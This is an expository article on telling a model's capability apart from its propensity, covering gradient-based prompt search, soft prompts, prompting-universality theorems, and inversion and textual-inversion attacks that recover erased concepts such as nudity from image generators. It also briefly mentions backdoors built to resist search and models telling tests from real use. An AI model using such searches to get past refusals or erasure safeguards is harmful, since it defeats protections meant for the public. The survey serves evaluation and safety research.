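# Separating what a model can produce from what it tends to produce

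## What a model can produce and what it tends to produce

A generative model is a computer program trained on many examples to produce new text, images or other data in response to an input. Chatbots and image generators run on such models. Safety testers distinguish a model's capability, which is what at least one input can make it produce, from its propensity, which is how often it produces the same thing in ordinary use. The two can differ greatly. For example, a chatbot that refuses almost every request for a poison recipe may still write it out in full for a user who finds the right wording.

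Testers can measure the gap between what a model can produce and what it tends to produce by searching over inputs. They keep the model's weights (the numbers set by training) fixed and vary the input until a particular output appears. They then separately count how often that output appears when the inputs aren't chosen to produce it. Both steps are harder than they sound, because this description doesn't specify which inputs the search may use or how to measure frequency.

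### From an input to an output

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the steps by which a language model turns a question into an answer. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, then passes the vectors through its layers and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, giving a token with score z a probability proportional to e^(z/T). T is a setting called the temperature. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the tokens with the highest scores. A sampling procedure then picks one token using a random seed, a starting value for the computer's random numbers. The program adds that token to the text and runs again to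 produce the next one.

The weights and the input determine only a distribution over possible answers, and the seed selects one answer from it. (Some systems always take the highest-scoring token, so the seed has no effect.) Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, work differently, but the seed still selects one output from a distribution. It determines an array of random noise, which the model removes step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture is left, so the same prompt with another seed gives a different picture.

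A search can intervene at four places on this path. The first is the text, which is all most people can change. As Harding and Sharadin note, someone who uses a commercial chatbot through a web page controls the prompt, while the developer holds everything else fixed. The second is the input vectors, which a tester with deeper access can adjust directly. A few vectors tuned this way make up a soft prompt. Because vectors vary continuously, the tester can use gradient descent, which nudges each number in whichever direction makes the wanted output more likely. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any words.

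A search can also adjust the latents, which are vectors at the start of generation or inside it, such as an image model's initial noise or a language model's activations (the intermediate numbers its layers compute). Or it can try one seed after another. In an image generator, these two methods are closely related because the seed determines the initial noise. But trying seeds only selects among noise arrays that ordinary use might also have produced, while adjusting the noise directly can lead to arrays that no seed would plausibly give.

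### Two kinds of claim

Take a test that every output either passes or fails, such as "contains a working recipe", and write p(x) for the probability, over random seeds, that input x leads to an output that passes. A capability claim then has this form: within a given search space and budget, a search can find some x for which p(x) is at least so high. A propensity claim has this form: when the inputs come from a given distribution, p(x) averages so much. The capability claim concerns something like a maximum, the propensity claim a mean. (If the search also chooses the seed, input and seed together settle the output, and what counts is how many seeds the tester had to try.)

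Each form of claim has details to fill in, and a claim that omits one is hard to assess or compare with another. The search space of inputs is the easiest to overlook. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) gives the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds correctly only when the sum fits into eight binary digits. Given 200 plus 100, a typical circuit would overflow and return 44, which is well-formed but wrong. "It can add" is therefore true only over a restricted set of inputs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a way of writing capability claims that specifies the inputs: "model f has capability g over domain A".

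A useful definition of capability has to include a computing budget. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random from the vocabulary. For any text, some run of UNIFORM produces it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular twenty-token sentence has a probability of about 1 in 10^94 per attempt, so no feasible search would find it. But if capability only requires that some seed produce the text, UNIFORM has every ability that a text can display. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) addresses the same problem by setting two thresholds on the probability of success under a limited computing budget. A task counts as out of reach below a tiny value and as reliably solvable above a higher one, so lucky guesses don't count as skill.

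The test of success needs care too, because a search over all possible inputs may find one that contains the answer. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The reply is correct but isn't evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin regard this as a general flaw in the idea that a model has an ability whenever some conditions exist in which it reliably succeeds. They think most practitioners use this idea. The definition of capability above is a version of it. They suggest counting only outputs that are best explained as directed at the task, and checking this by varying the input. A model that is adding should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if the plus sign is replaced by the word "plus". A tester can build such a check into the test of success for some tasks, but not for ones like translation,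 where almost any change to the input also changes the task. The check is also unnecessary for some outputs, such as hate speech, where Harding and Sharadin allow that a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern.

A measured propensity depends on the reference distribution, the population of inputs over which the tester takes the rate. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 40% of requests for comments on the user's own writing and in 2% of factual questions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 21%. If requests for comments are a tenth of real traffic and factual questions are the rest, the rate in use is 5.8%. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, criticise single propensity scores because they depend on the benchmark's mix of situations. Even a test with the same mix as real traffic may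 give the wrong rate, because a model may behave differently when tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, observe that models have become more prone to distinguish tests from real use.

Linguists since Noam Chomsky in 1965 have drawn a similar distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is displaying it successfully on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to AI models, as does *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). The distinction explains why a failed trial does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Propensity differs from both competence and performance because it is how often a model shows a behaviour over many occasions, on most of which nobody has asked for it.

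### Two invented models

Suppose two chatbots sometimes print a private person's home address. Model A does so once in a million ordinary prompts, but a search has found one peculiar input that makes it print an address 90% of the time. Model B does so once in a thousand ordinary prompts, and the same search, with the same budget, has found no input that makes it print an address more than 1% of the time.

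A tester who ranks the models by the best input found will judge A far more dangerous, at 90% against 1%. But if the public sends each model a million ordinary queries, A will print about one address and B about 1,000. These figures are consistent because a maximum and a mean can vary independently over a large space of inputs. A's peculiar input must be very rare in normal traffic, though, because if it appeared more than about once per million queries, it would by itself push A's rate above one in a million.

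Even A, the model with the low rate, would do harm at scale. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users. If that many people each sent a model one ordinary query each week, A would print about 700 addresses a week and B would print 700,000.

Both rankings are correct, but they answer different questions, and each holds only under the conditions it assumes. If A's peculiar input became public and people used it in one query out of every 900, A's rate would rise to about one in a thousand, matching B's, with no change to A's weights. The 1% for B comes from one search and is a lower bound on the rate its worst input can produce, since a better search might find a worse input. A tester who runs 100,000 ordinary prompts on A has about a 90% chance of seeing no address at all.

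### How the distinction entered AI safety

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues introduced the distinction to AI safety in roughly its present form in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, other AI companies, universities and research institutes. They asked developers to test how capable a model is of causing tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, using dangerous-capability evaluations, and how inclined it is to cause such harm, using alignment evaluations. They also proposed a rule of thumb based mainly on capability, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be able to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions.

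Shevlane and colleagues' two kinds of evaluation do not correspond exactly to searching and counting. They say an alignment evaluation should check, among other things, whether the model resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities, which is a question about what a search can bring out. They also recommend gradient-based adversarial testing, in which a program automatically adjusts inputs to provoke bad behaviour, to find alignment failures. A failure found this way shows that the behaviour is possible under some input, but not how often it would occur.

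Two years later the distinction was widely accepted. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper and others drew up around a conference of more than 100 participants, treats assessing capabilities and assessing propensities as successive steps. It says evaluators must elicit and assess potentially dangerous capabilities to assess certain hazards. It then calls assessing the system's propensities to use those capabilities "necessary" for judging how likely they are to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, keeps both steps but calls the second "also useful" instead of "necessary".

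The weaker wording is easier to defend. For harm that arises in everyday use, as with the addresses, any estimate of likelihood requires a rate. For harm that would come from a few determined people, the rate in everyday use is of little use, and the number of such people and how hard the search would be for them matter more. The 2026 edition also calls for evaluation reports to document the elicitation procedure (the steps taken to draw out the model's best performance), the success criteria, and the assumptions that connect observed behaviour to risk. Those items cover much of what a capability claim must include, but the list does not mention a reference distribution by name.

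### Propensity and motive

In everyday speech, a propensity suggests an inclination, and some of the literature uses the word that way. The *Singapore Consensus*, when discussing loss of control, describes propensities as "how often and why" AI systems use their abilities to undermine human control. Here, propensity means only how often a model behaves in a certain way, which implies nothing about what the model wants, or whether it wants anything. UNIFORM has propensities in this sense because it produces each word at a calculable rate.

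In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish informally between what a system can do and what it tends to do. They prefer the term "propensity" to "alignment", partly because it is less loaded. This restraint limits prediction. Someone who knew why a model flatters its users could predict what it would do in situations that no test had covered, whereas a measured rate of flattery holds for the distribution of cases tested and perhaps not beyond. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to recover some of that predictive power with formal scales, on which a model's estimated position helps to forecast its behaviour on new tasks.

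The evidence for a motive is usually much thinner than the evidence for a rate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a successful demonstration of an ability is, alone, weak evidence about when the system will use it. Inferring what a model can do from a low rate is just as risky. Suppose one chatbot cannot program, and another programs expertly but has learned in training to refuse requests for malicious code. If neither writes working malware in a month of ordinary traffic, both have an observed rate of zero. Counting more outputs of the same kind may never distinguish them. A search over inputs might, if it finds wording that gets past the second chatbot's refusals but no wording that helps the first.

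## What theory says a search over inputs can prove

Suppose a search finds wording that makes a chatbot write working malware. This proves that such an input exists, and anyone can check by running it. If the search finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether no such input exists or this search, with its limited budget, missed it.

A tester can easily miss a prompt that works because there are so many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of twenty tokens, so a tester who tries a billion of them has covered about one in 10^85. Suppose the tester picks the billion at random and all of them fail. By a standard statistical rule, zero successes in n independent trials put the success rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses this rule to set a ceiling of about 2.3% on the success rate for a task that a model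 fails in all of 128 attempts. For the billion prompts, the ceiling is three in a billion. Random sampling can therefore put a low ceiling on the average success rate across all prompts, but not on the success rate of the best prompt, because about 3 × 10^85 prompts could still work.

Practical searches usually follow gradients or start from promising wording, so they find inputs that random sampling would almost never hit. Their failures still aren't much stronger evidence that the input sought doesn't exist, because a series of small improvements may end at an input that no small change improves, while a much better one lies elsewhere. Designers can even use cryptography to build behaviours into a model that, under standard assumptions, provably resist every efficient search, although an input that triggers them exists.

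A failed search does prove absence if it tried everything. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports such a search. The researchers trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, then looked for a prefix, a sequence placed before the input, that would make the predictions optimal for a coin with a bias of 0.2. They tried every six-token sequence, and none worked. A soft prompt could make the predictions optimal, so the search proved absence only for six-token prefixes.

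### Why "can produce" needs a threshold

Like the random model UNIFORM, a real model under ordinary sampling gives nearly every string some chance of appearing, so researchers choose a cut-off for what counts as capability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability only if the chance of a correct answer in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, usually between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats anything below about 2.3% as effectively zero, so a question that a model answers correctly 2% of the time would meet only the first standard.

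No property of the model determines which threshold is right. A sensible choice depends on how many attempts someone could make and how easily they could recognise a success. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A tester concerned about an attacker who can make a million attempts should set the threshold far lower than a tester concerned about a casual user.

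### Reachable sets

Control theory studies which states an operator can steer a system into. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to language models. In their set-up, the model receives text that the user cannot change, but the user can put a prompt in front of it. The reachable set for that text contains every output that some prompt can produce. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Each prompt then either produces a given output or doesn't, and no threshold is needed to decide whether it counts. They also ruled out the trivial solution in which the user writes the output instead of the model.

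A model is fully controllable if every possible output is reachable from every fixed text. Nobody could check that, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version called k-ε controllability, which is measured on a dataset that pairs fixed texts with wanted outputs. A model is k-ε controllable on the dataset if prompts of at most k tokens can reach the wanted output for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs. With k = 10 and ε = 0.03, prompts of ten tokens or fewer can reach the wanted output for at least 97% of the pairs.

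The researchers measured this on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are older and much weaker than current models. The fixed texts came from Wikipedia, and the wanted output was always a single token. The search first tried prompts of one to three tokens, then prompts of up to ten tokens, using gradients to choose which tokens to swap. It succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three models when the wanted token was the one that came next in the original article, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked as most likely. When the researchers drew wanted tokens evenly from the whole ranking, the search succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b.

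Some of the tokens the model had ranked least likely became its top choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens for which the search found a prompt, a token's original rank had little bearing on how long the prompt had to be. An output's rarity under one input is therefore poor evidence that it is hard to produce with another.

Bhargava and colleagues describe the remaining 54% of Falcon-7b's tokens as unreachable, but they acknowledge that such experiments give only a lower bound on the reachable set. A better search might have reached more. The results also concern single tokens, whereas a recipe or a program has hundreds, each of which must follow correctly from the ones before.

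The same paper proves a limit in the other direction for a single attention layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which tokens exchange information through attention. At each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with more weight on those that match the current position best. Bhargava and colleagues split this average into a part from the fixed text and a part from the prompt. To hit a target exactly, the prompt's part must cancel any portion of the fixed text's part that points away from the target. When prompt vectors are limited in size, the most they can cancel is proportional to the number of prompt tokens, k. If the amount to be cancelled exceeds this limit, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target. This result requires no search, but it covers only a single attention layer, and language models stack many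 layers with other operations between them.

### Prompts that can produce any function

Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a large enough neural network with the right weights can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. More recent proofs show that some transformers can do the same with fixed weights, given the right prompt, and also show where the function comes from.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) considers functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another and whose outputs change at a limited rate as the inputs change. Rounding all inputs and outputs to a grid leaves a finite number of possible functions. The paper constructs a transformer that stores all of them and uses the prompt as an index number to select one. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), objects that the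 weights in this construction aren't truly fixed, because a smaller error requires a finer grid, and a finer grid requires a deeper transformer.

An earlier paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), avoids that weakness. It proves that a single attention head, the basic unit of an attention layer, can approximate any continuous function, and that a longer prefix gives a smaller error. Each vector in the prefix holds a location and the function's value at that location. Attention gives the most weight to the stored locations closest to the input, so the output is an average of nearby values. The proof places all inputs on the surface of a sphere, where the score that attention uses for matching corresponds to distance.

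*Ask, and it shall be given* goes further and proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each. An ordinary computer can do the same given the right programs, but we wouldn't count every possible program among a new laptop's abilities.

The prompts in these proofs can be extremely long. Petrov's thesis gives a prefix length that is guaranteed to suffice for an error of ε. This length grows as 1/ε raised to the power 10 + 14m + 4m², where m is the dimension of the sphere. The proof requires m to be at least 8, which makes the power at least 378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by at least about 10^114. Petrov notes that much shorter prefixes might be enough. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) calculates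 that another construction, by Hu and colleagues, would need a prompt of size more than 10^(10^640) to memorise two pairs of short inputs and outputs. The universe has about 10^80 atoms, so no search could find or even store such a prompt, although it exists mathematically.

These constructions also rely on weights that the researchers chose for the purpose. Petrov says it is an open question whether training on real data ever produces a model with this property. But Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that specially chosen weights aren't necessary. They used a network with one attention layer and random, untrained weights. With probability one, for any function in a broad class (roughly, those that don't change too abruptly), there is a soft prompt that makes this network approximate it.

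Hsu and Lai also explain how to construct the prompt. They take sample points where the function's value is known and, for each point, solve a system of linear equations to get one prompt vector. Together, the vectors make the network imitate the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a statistical method from 1964 that predicts an unknown value by averaging nearby known values. The same prompt works for every query.

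The network had learned nothing, and everything specific to the function came from the sample values that Hsu and Lai put into the prompt. So if a tester can use soft prompts of any length, with vectors of any size, finding one that makes a model perform a task doesn't show that the model learned the task in training. Hsu and Lai's theorem covers numerical functions of a single input vector, which are far simpler than writing malware, but it shows that a prompt can make a network compute something it never learned.

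### What no prompt can do to a fixed model

Other theorems apply to a given model and show that some outputs are unreachable. The simplest is a counting argument. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, each prompt produces exactly one output, so, as Petrov points out, there can't be more distinct outputs than prompts. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of twenty tokens but 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, so almost no 100-token string is reachable from a twenty-token prompt. However, nearly all those strings are gibberish, and we can't tell from the count whether a particular dangerous recipe is reachable.

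This count doesn't limit soft prompts, because their vectors vary continuously. Llama-7b has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so one-token text prompts can produce at most 32,000 different completions. By varying a single input vector instead, Petrov found 46,812 different ten-token completions without searching exhaustively.

Meyer and colleagues proved that even soft prompts have limits for every transformer. Suppose a tester wants one soft prompt that makes a given model return a chosen answer to each of k questions. Similar prompts lead to similar answers, so the tester can divide the space of prompts into small cells and treat all prompts in a cell as equivalent. The number of cells limits how many distinct sets of answers the model can give. Once k exceeds a certain multiple of the prompt's length, the share of possible answer sets that soft prompts can produce shrinks exponentially.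 A second theorem limits k regardless of the prompt's length. Both theorems assume a limit on the size of the prompt's vectors. Hsu and Lai's construction has no such limit, and its vectors grow as the prompt gets longer. Like the counting argument, these theorems show that most answer sets are unreachable but don't identify which ones.

Petrov proves a more specific restriction on what a prefix can do inside one attention layer. If the prefix takes a share α of the attention at some position, the weight on every other token is multiplied by 1 − α. Suppose three words had weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the prefix takes half the attention. The words now have 30%, 15% and 5%, in the same order and the same proportions. For a prefix of one vector, the layer's new output is

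α × (a fixed vector from the prefix) + (1 − α) × (the old output).

Changing the model's weights could put the third word first, but a prefix can't do so within that layer. The prefix can have more complicated effects later, because the layer's altered output feeds into the next layer and can change the attention there.

To see whether this matters in practice, Petrov trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Retraining its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy. Tuning a one-vector prefix for the same task instead gave 0%. The trained model attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that order.

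In another experiment, Petrov trained a 40-layer model on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two. With a tuned prefix of twelve vectors, the model could sort up and then add one with 93% accuracy, though it had not been trained on that combination. On a task that required counting how often each digit appeared, the best prefix found gave only 1% accuracy. Petrov concludes that prefixes can bring out and combine skills from training but may be unable to teach new ones. If so, success with a short prefix is good evidence that the model already had the skills. The 1% result is weaker evidence that the model lacked the counting skill, because the search may have missed a better prefix, and no theorem rules one out for a model that deep.

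Wang and colleagues prove a limit on prompting that holds at every prompt length. For a single transformer layer that meets some mild conditions, they construct two training examples for which no prompt can make the layer answer both correctly, though retraining its weights can. This is compatible with Hsu and Lai's result, which also uses one attention layer, because the inputs differ. Wang and colleagues' two examples end in the same token, and the layer produces its answer at that token's position. The prompt therefore pushes both answers in the same direction, even when they need to move in different ones. In Hsu and Lai's set-up, the final tokens differ, so each can draw on a different part of the prompt.

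The networks trained on coin flips have a similar limit. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* reports that a soft prompt could adapt them to a single coin but not to a mixture of two coins with different biases. For an ideal predictor trained on coins of every bias, a prompt works like a record of earlier flips. More flips narrow its estimate towards one bias and can't leave it split between two. Soft prompts improved the real networks' predictions for the mixture but didn't make them optimal, while some methods that changed the weights did.

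### Reliable success if the model were trying

On Harding and Sharadin's account, roughly, a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it tried, where "trying" means only that its outputs are best explained as directed at the task. A chatbot that refuses to write malware may therefore still be able to write it, because a refusal isn't a failed attempt. This account is stricter than counting a model as capable whenever a suitable input exists, which would make an untrained network capable of almost anything.

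An input found by brute-force optimisation is a hard case for this account. Suppose a search finds a string of twenty tokens with no readable meaning, and a chatbot writes working malware whenever the string follows a request for it. If the chatbot had complied with the request alone, the request would be a reason to regard the output as an attempt at the task, but a meaningless string provides no such reason. If the tester's only evidence that the model was trying is that it succeeded, the requirement to try does not exclude any successful output.

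A tester can apply Harding and Sharadin's method of varying the input by keeping the string and asking for a different program in a different programming language. If the chatbot writes the new program correctly, the string has probably removed an obstacle, such as the habit of refusing, and the account rightly counts this as an ability. If the same malware appears whatever the request, the string has only selected one fixed text.

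But Hsu and Lai's random network would pass this test. With the right soft prompt, it reliably gives a different and approximately correct answer to each new query. It seems more accurate to credit the ability to the network and the prompt together, but then the tester needs a way to judge how much each contributed.

The size of a prompt gives a rough guide to how much of the output it could have supplied. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most 312 bits, or 39 bytes. If a chatbot correctly writes hundreds of different programs with the same 20-token string added to each request, nearly all the necessary knowledge must come from its weights or from the requests. Twenty soft-prompt vectors of 4,096 numbers each, stored at 16 bits per number, can hold about 164 kilobytes, enough for the text of a short novel.

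## Seed and latent search in image generators

Given an existing picture, a tester can search for a starting noise that makes an image generator reproduce it. Researchers have mostly tried this on models altered to stop generating something, such as nudity or an artist's style. When a prompt names the forbidden thing, these models usually produce something else, but searching for the right starting noise usually recovers it. It's harder to tell whether the recovered picture came from the model's weights, because the starting noise is large enough to encode a whole picture.

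### From noise to picture and back

Most of the experiments below used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a freely available image generator from 2022. It doesn't work directly on pixels. An encoder compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a code of 16,384 numbers, and a decoder turns such codes back into pictures. During training, a program takes the code of a training picture, z₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

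z_t = √ā_t · z₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here t counts the steps from clean to noisy, and ā_t falls from 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The network receives the noisy code, the step number and the picture's caption, and training adjusts its weights until it predicts the noise well.

To draw a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, often 50 of them. At each stage the network predicts the noise, and subtracting that prediction gives a rough guess at the finished code. The program then mixes the predicted noise back in, a little more weakly than before, and repeats. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, write out the rule for a popular procedure called DDIM:

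z_{t−1} = √ā_{t−1} · (guess at z₀) + √(1 − ā_{t−1}) · (predicted noise)

In its standard form DDIM adds no fresh randomness, so the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the picture.

Inversion applies this rule in reverse. It starts with the code of a given picture and solves for z₁, then z₂, and so on up to pure noise. Calculating z_t exactly requires the network's prediction at z_t, which can't be computed until z_t is known. Ordinary DDIM inversion uses the prediction at z_{t−1} instead, since neighbouring steps are similar. The small errors add up, so newer methods repeat each step several times, adjusting z_t until it is consistent with the network's prediction for it. Papers often call the final array a latent seed. If the inversion has worked, the model will redraw the picture from it.

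An early use of seed search was to help models draw subjects that are rare in their training data. Samuel and colleagues introduced SeedSelect for this in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023). As *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) describes it, SeedSelect takes a few photographs of the rare subject, inverts them, refines the resulting noise and draws new pictures from it. The new pictures needn't look like the photographs. For a gymnast's horizontal bar, for example, SeedSelect drew a variety of pictures that got the scene right. Some later work returned to changing the prompt. R2F, discussed in *ADAPT* (2026), asks a chatbot for a more common description and alternates it with the rare one while the model draws.

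### Redrawing what a model has unlearned

Developers could stop an image generator from producing something by retraining it without the offending pictures, but that is expensive. Concept erasure is cheaper and usually adjusts an existing model's weights until prompts that name the concept no longer produce it. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested nine erasure methods on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a kind of fish), though they did not test every method on every concept. They inverted pictures of each concept using the erased model and the picture's caption, then had the same model redraw them.

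The copies were close. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured them by peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, and treated 25 decibels as the threshold for high quality, which means a typical pixel error of about 6% of the full brightness range. Average PSNR ranged from about 27 decibels for Van Gogh to 34 decibels, or a typical error of about 2%, for nudity. For all eight methods tested on nudity, a detector found nudity in every redrawn picture.

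A close copy means little if the noise behind it is so peculiar that no random draw would resemble it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore scored each array by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower for arrays that the standard normal distribution makes more probable. For an array of k numbers, the score is

(k/2) · log(2π) + ½ · (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_k²)

With 16,384 numbers, a real random draw scores about 23,250, give or take 90. To judge a whole set of pictures, the researchers compared the distribution of their scores with the distribution for real random draws. They measured the gap by the earth mover's distance, which is the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. They then divided it by the same gap for ordinary photographs:

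relative distance = (gap between erased-concept pictures and random noise) / (gap between ordinary photographs and random noise)

At a value of 1, pictures of the erased concept need noise no stranger than ordinary photographs do. Good erasure should make the value large, and the paper illustrates a successful case with 43. The highest value in the experiments was 2.49, for parachutes after a method called ESD, which fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept. (The appendix gives 2.43 for the same case.)

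Erasure explains little of even that figure, since the original model scored 2.17 on parachutes. On tench, the original scored 0.52, and six of the seven erased models scored between 0.42 and 0.53. The ratio seems to depend more on the kind of picture than on whether anyone has tried to erase it. A low ratio doesn't mean that the noise is typical. In the one model whose scores the paper plots, the arrays for ordinary photographs also had a different distribution from real random draws.

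Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for several starting arrays that produce the same picture. They took an unrelated photograph, adjusted its code until the decoder produced the wanted picture, and inverted from there. Using different photographs, they found at least ten arrays for each of five pictures per concept. The copies were rougher, averaging about 23 decibels for Van Gogh and churches, below the paper's mark of 25. The relative distance reached 6.57 for Van Gogh after ESD, though it was already 4.89 for the original model on the same test. They suggest that complete erasure may be intractable because so many arrays lead to each picture.

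### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

After the concept "church" is erased from an image generator, the model might still be able to draw a church but no longer respond to the word, or it might have become bad at drawing churches whatever method is used to elicit them. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first case guidance-based avoidance and the second destruction-based removal. To tell them apart, they tested seven erasure methods with several kinds of search, using ten objects and three art styles.

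One was textual inversion, in which the tester adds an invented word to the prompt and tunes the vector that stands for it, like a soft prompt of a single vector. The vector is tuned to help the network predict the noise in noisy copies of example pictures. If the search succeeds, prompts with the invented word produce the concept from any starting noise. Lu and colleagues used 100 example pictures and 3,000 rounds of tuning.

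Textual inversion recovered erased objects after one erasure method but not after another. Unified concept editing (UCE) changes only the weights through which the prompt influences the picture. After UCE, a classifier recognised the erased object in 4.4% of pictures from plain prompts and in 71.2% with textual inversion. The same models drew unrelated objects recognisably 75.0% of the time, so the search undid nearly all of the erasure. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. After gradient ascent, the rate was 0.6% both with plain prompts and with textual inversion.

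The other searches were:

- **Adversarial prompts.** A program called UnlearnDiffAtk tunes the prompt to bring the concept back.
- **Extra noise.** The tester adds more random noise than usual at each step, tries 24 settings per prompt, and keeps the picture that best matches the concept's name according to CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures fit text.
- **Completion.** The original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the erased model finishes the picture.
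- **Inpainting.** The tester blanks out the middle of a picture of the concept, and the model fills the gap.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the rate for unrelated objects that the model should still be able to draw.

| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | Adversarial prompts | Extra noise | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Inpainting | Unrelated objects |
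|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
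| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 52.2 |

Textual inversion was the strongest search overall, but others sometimes worked where it failed. Against STEREO, which trains the model on adversarial prompts, textual inversion recovered the object in 6.3% of pictures, compared with 21.2% when the original model did the first ten steps. In some cases, neither textual inversion nor UnlearnDiffAtk could get a church out of a model treated with STEREO or gradient ascent, but adding noise brought the church back with the same prompt and seed. The task-vector method, which fine-tunes a model towards the concept and then moves the weights the opposite way, also resisted textual inversion. Yet a model treated this way still filled a gap in Van Gogh's *Starry Night* with a recognisable piece of the painting. A tester who used only the optimised searches would have underestimated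 what these models could still produce.

The inpainting percentages are misleading. The blank square covered only 19% of the picture and the classifier saw the whole picture, so it may have recognized the object from the parts that were still visible. CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more informative. They were 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 after UCE and 22.7 after STEREO.

The figures for extra noise also need care because each comes from the best of 24 attempts. Something that appears in one of every hundred pictures will appear at least once in about 21% of batches of 24. The extra noise may also matter less than it seems, since a standard sampler with an ordinary amount of randomness gave about 17% for UCE, compared with 21.9% with the added noise.

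The half-finished pictures in the completion test carry some information about the object, but the UCE models must have contributed a good deal themselves. They produced a recognisable object 62.1% of the time, while models treated with gradient ascent did so only 3.2% of the time with half-finished pictures from the same source. Gradient ascent does general damage, as the last column shows, but this probably doesn't explain a fall to 3.2%, because those models still drew unrelated objects recognisably 52.2% of the time.

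### Searching without the erased model

Inversion and textual inversion normally require the erased model's weights, which a company may not release. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the original, unerased model could be used instead. They erased ten everyday categories, such as cats and trucks, using ESD, UCE and Receler, which includes training against adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an object detector found the erased object. For comparison, the original model produced the object 96.1% of the time from a plain prompt.

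| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Invented word, tuned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
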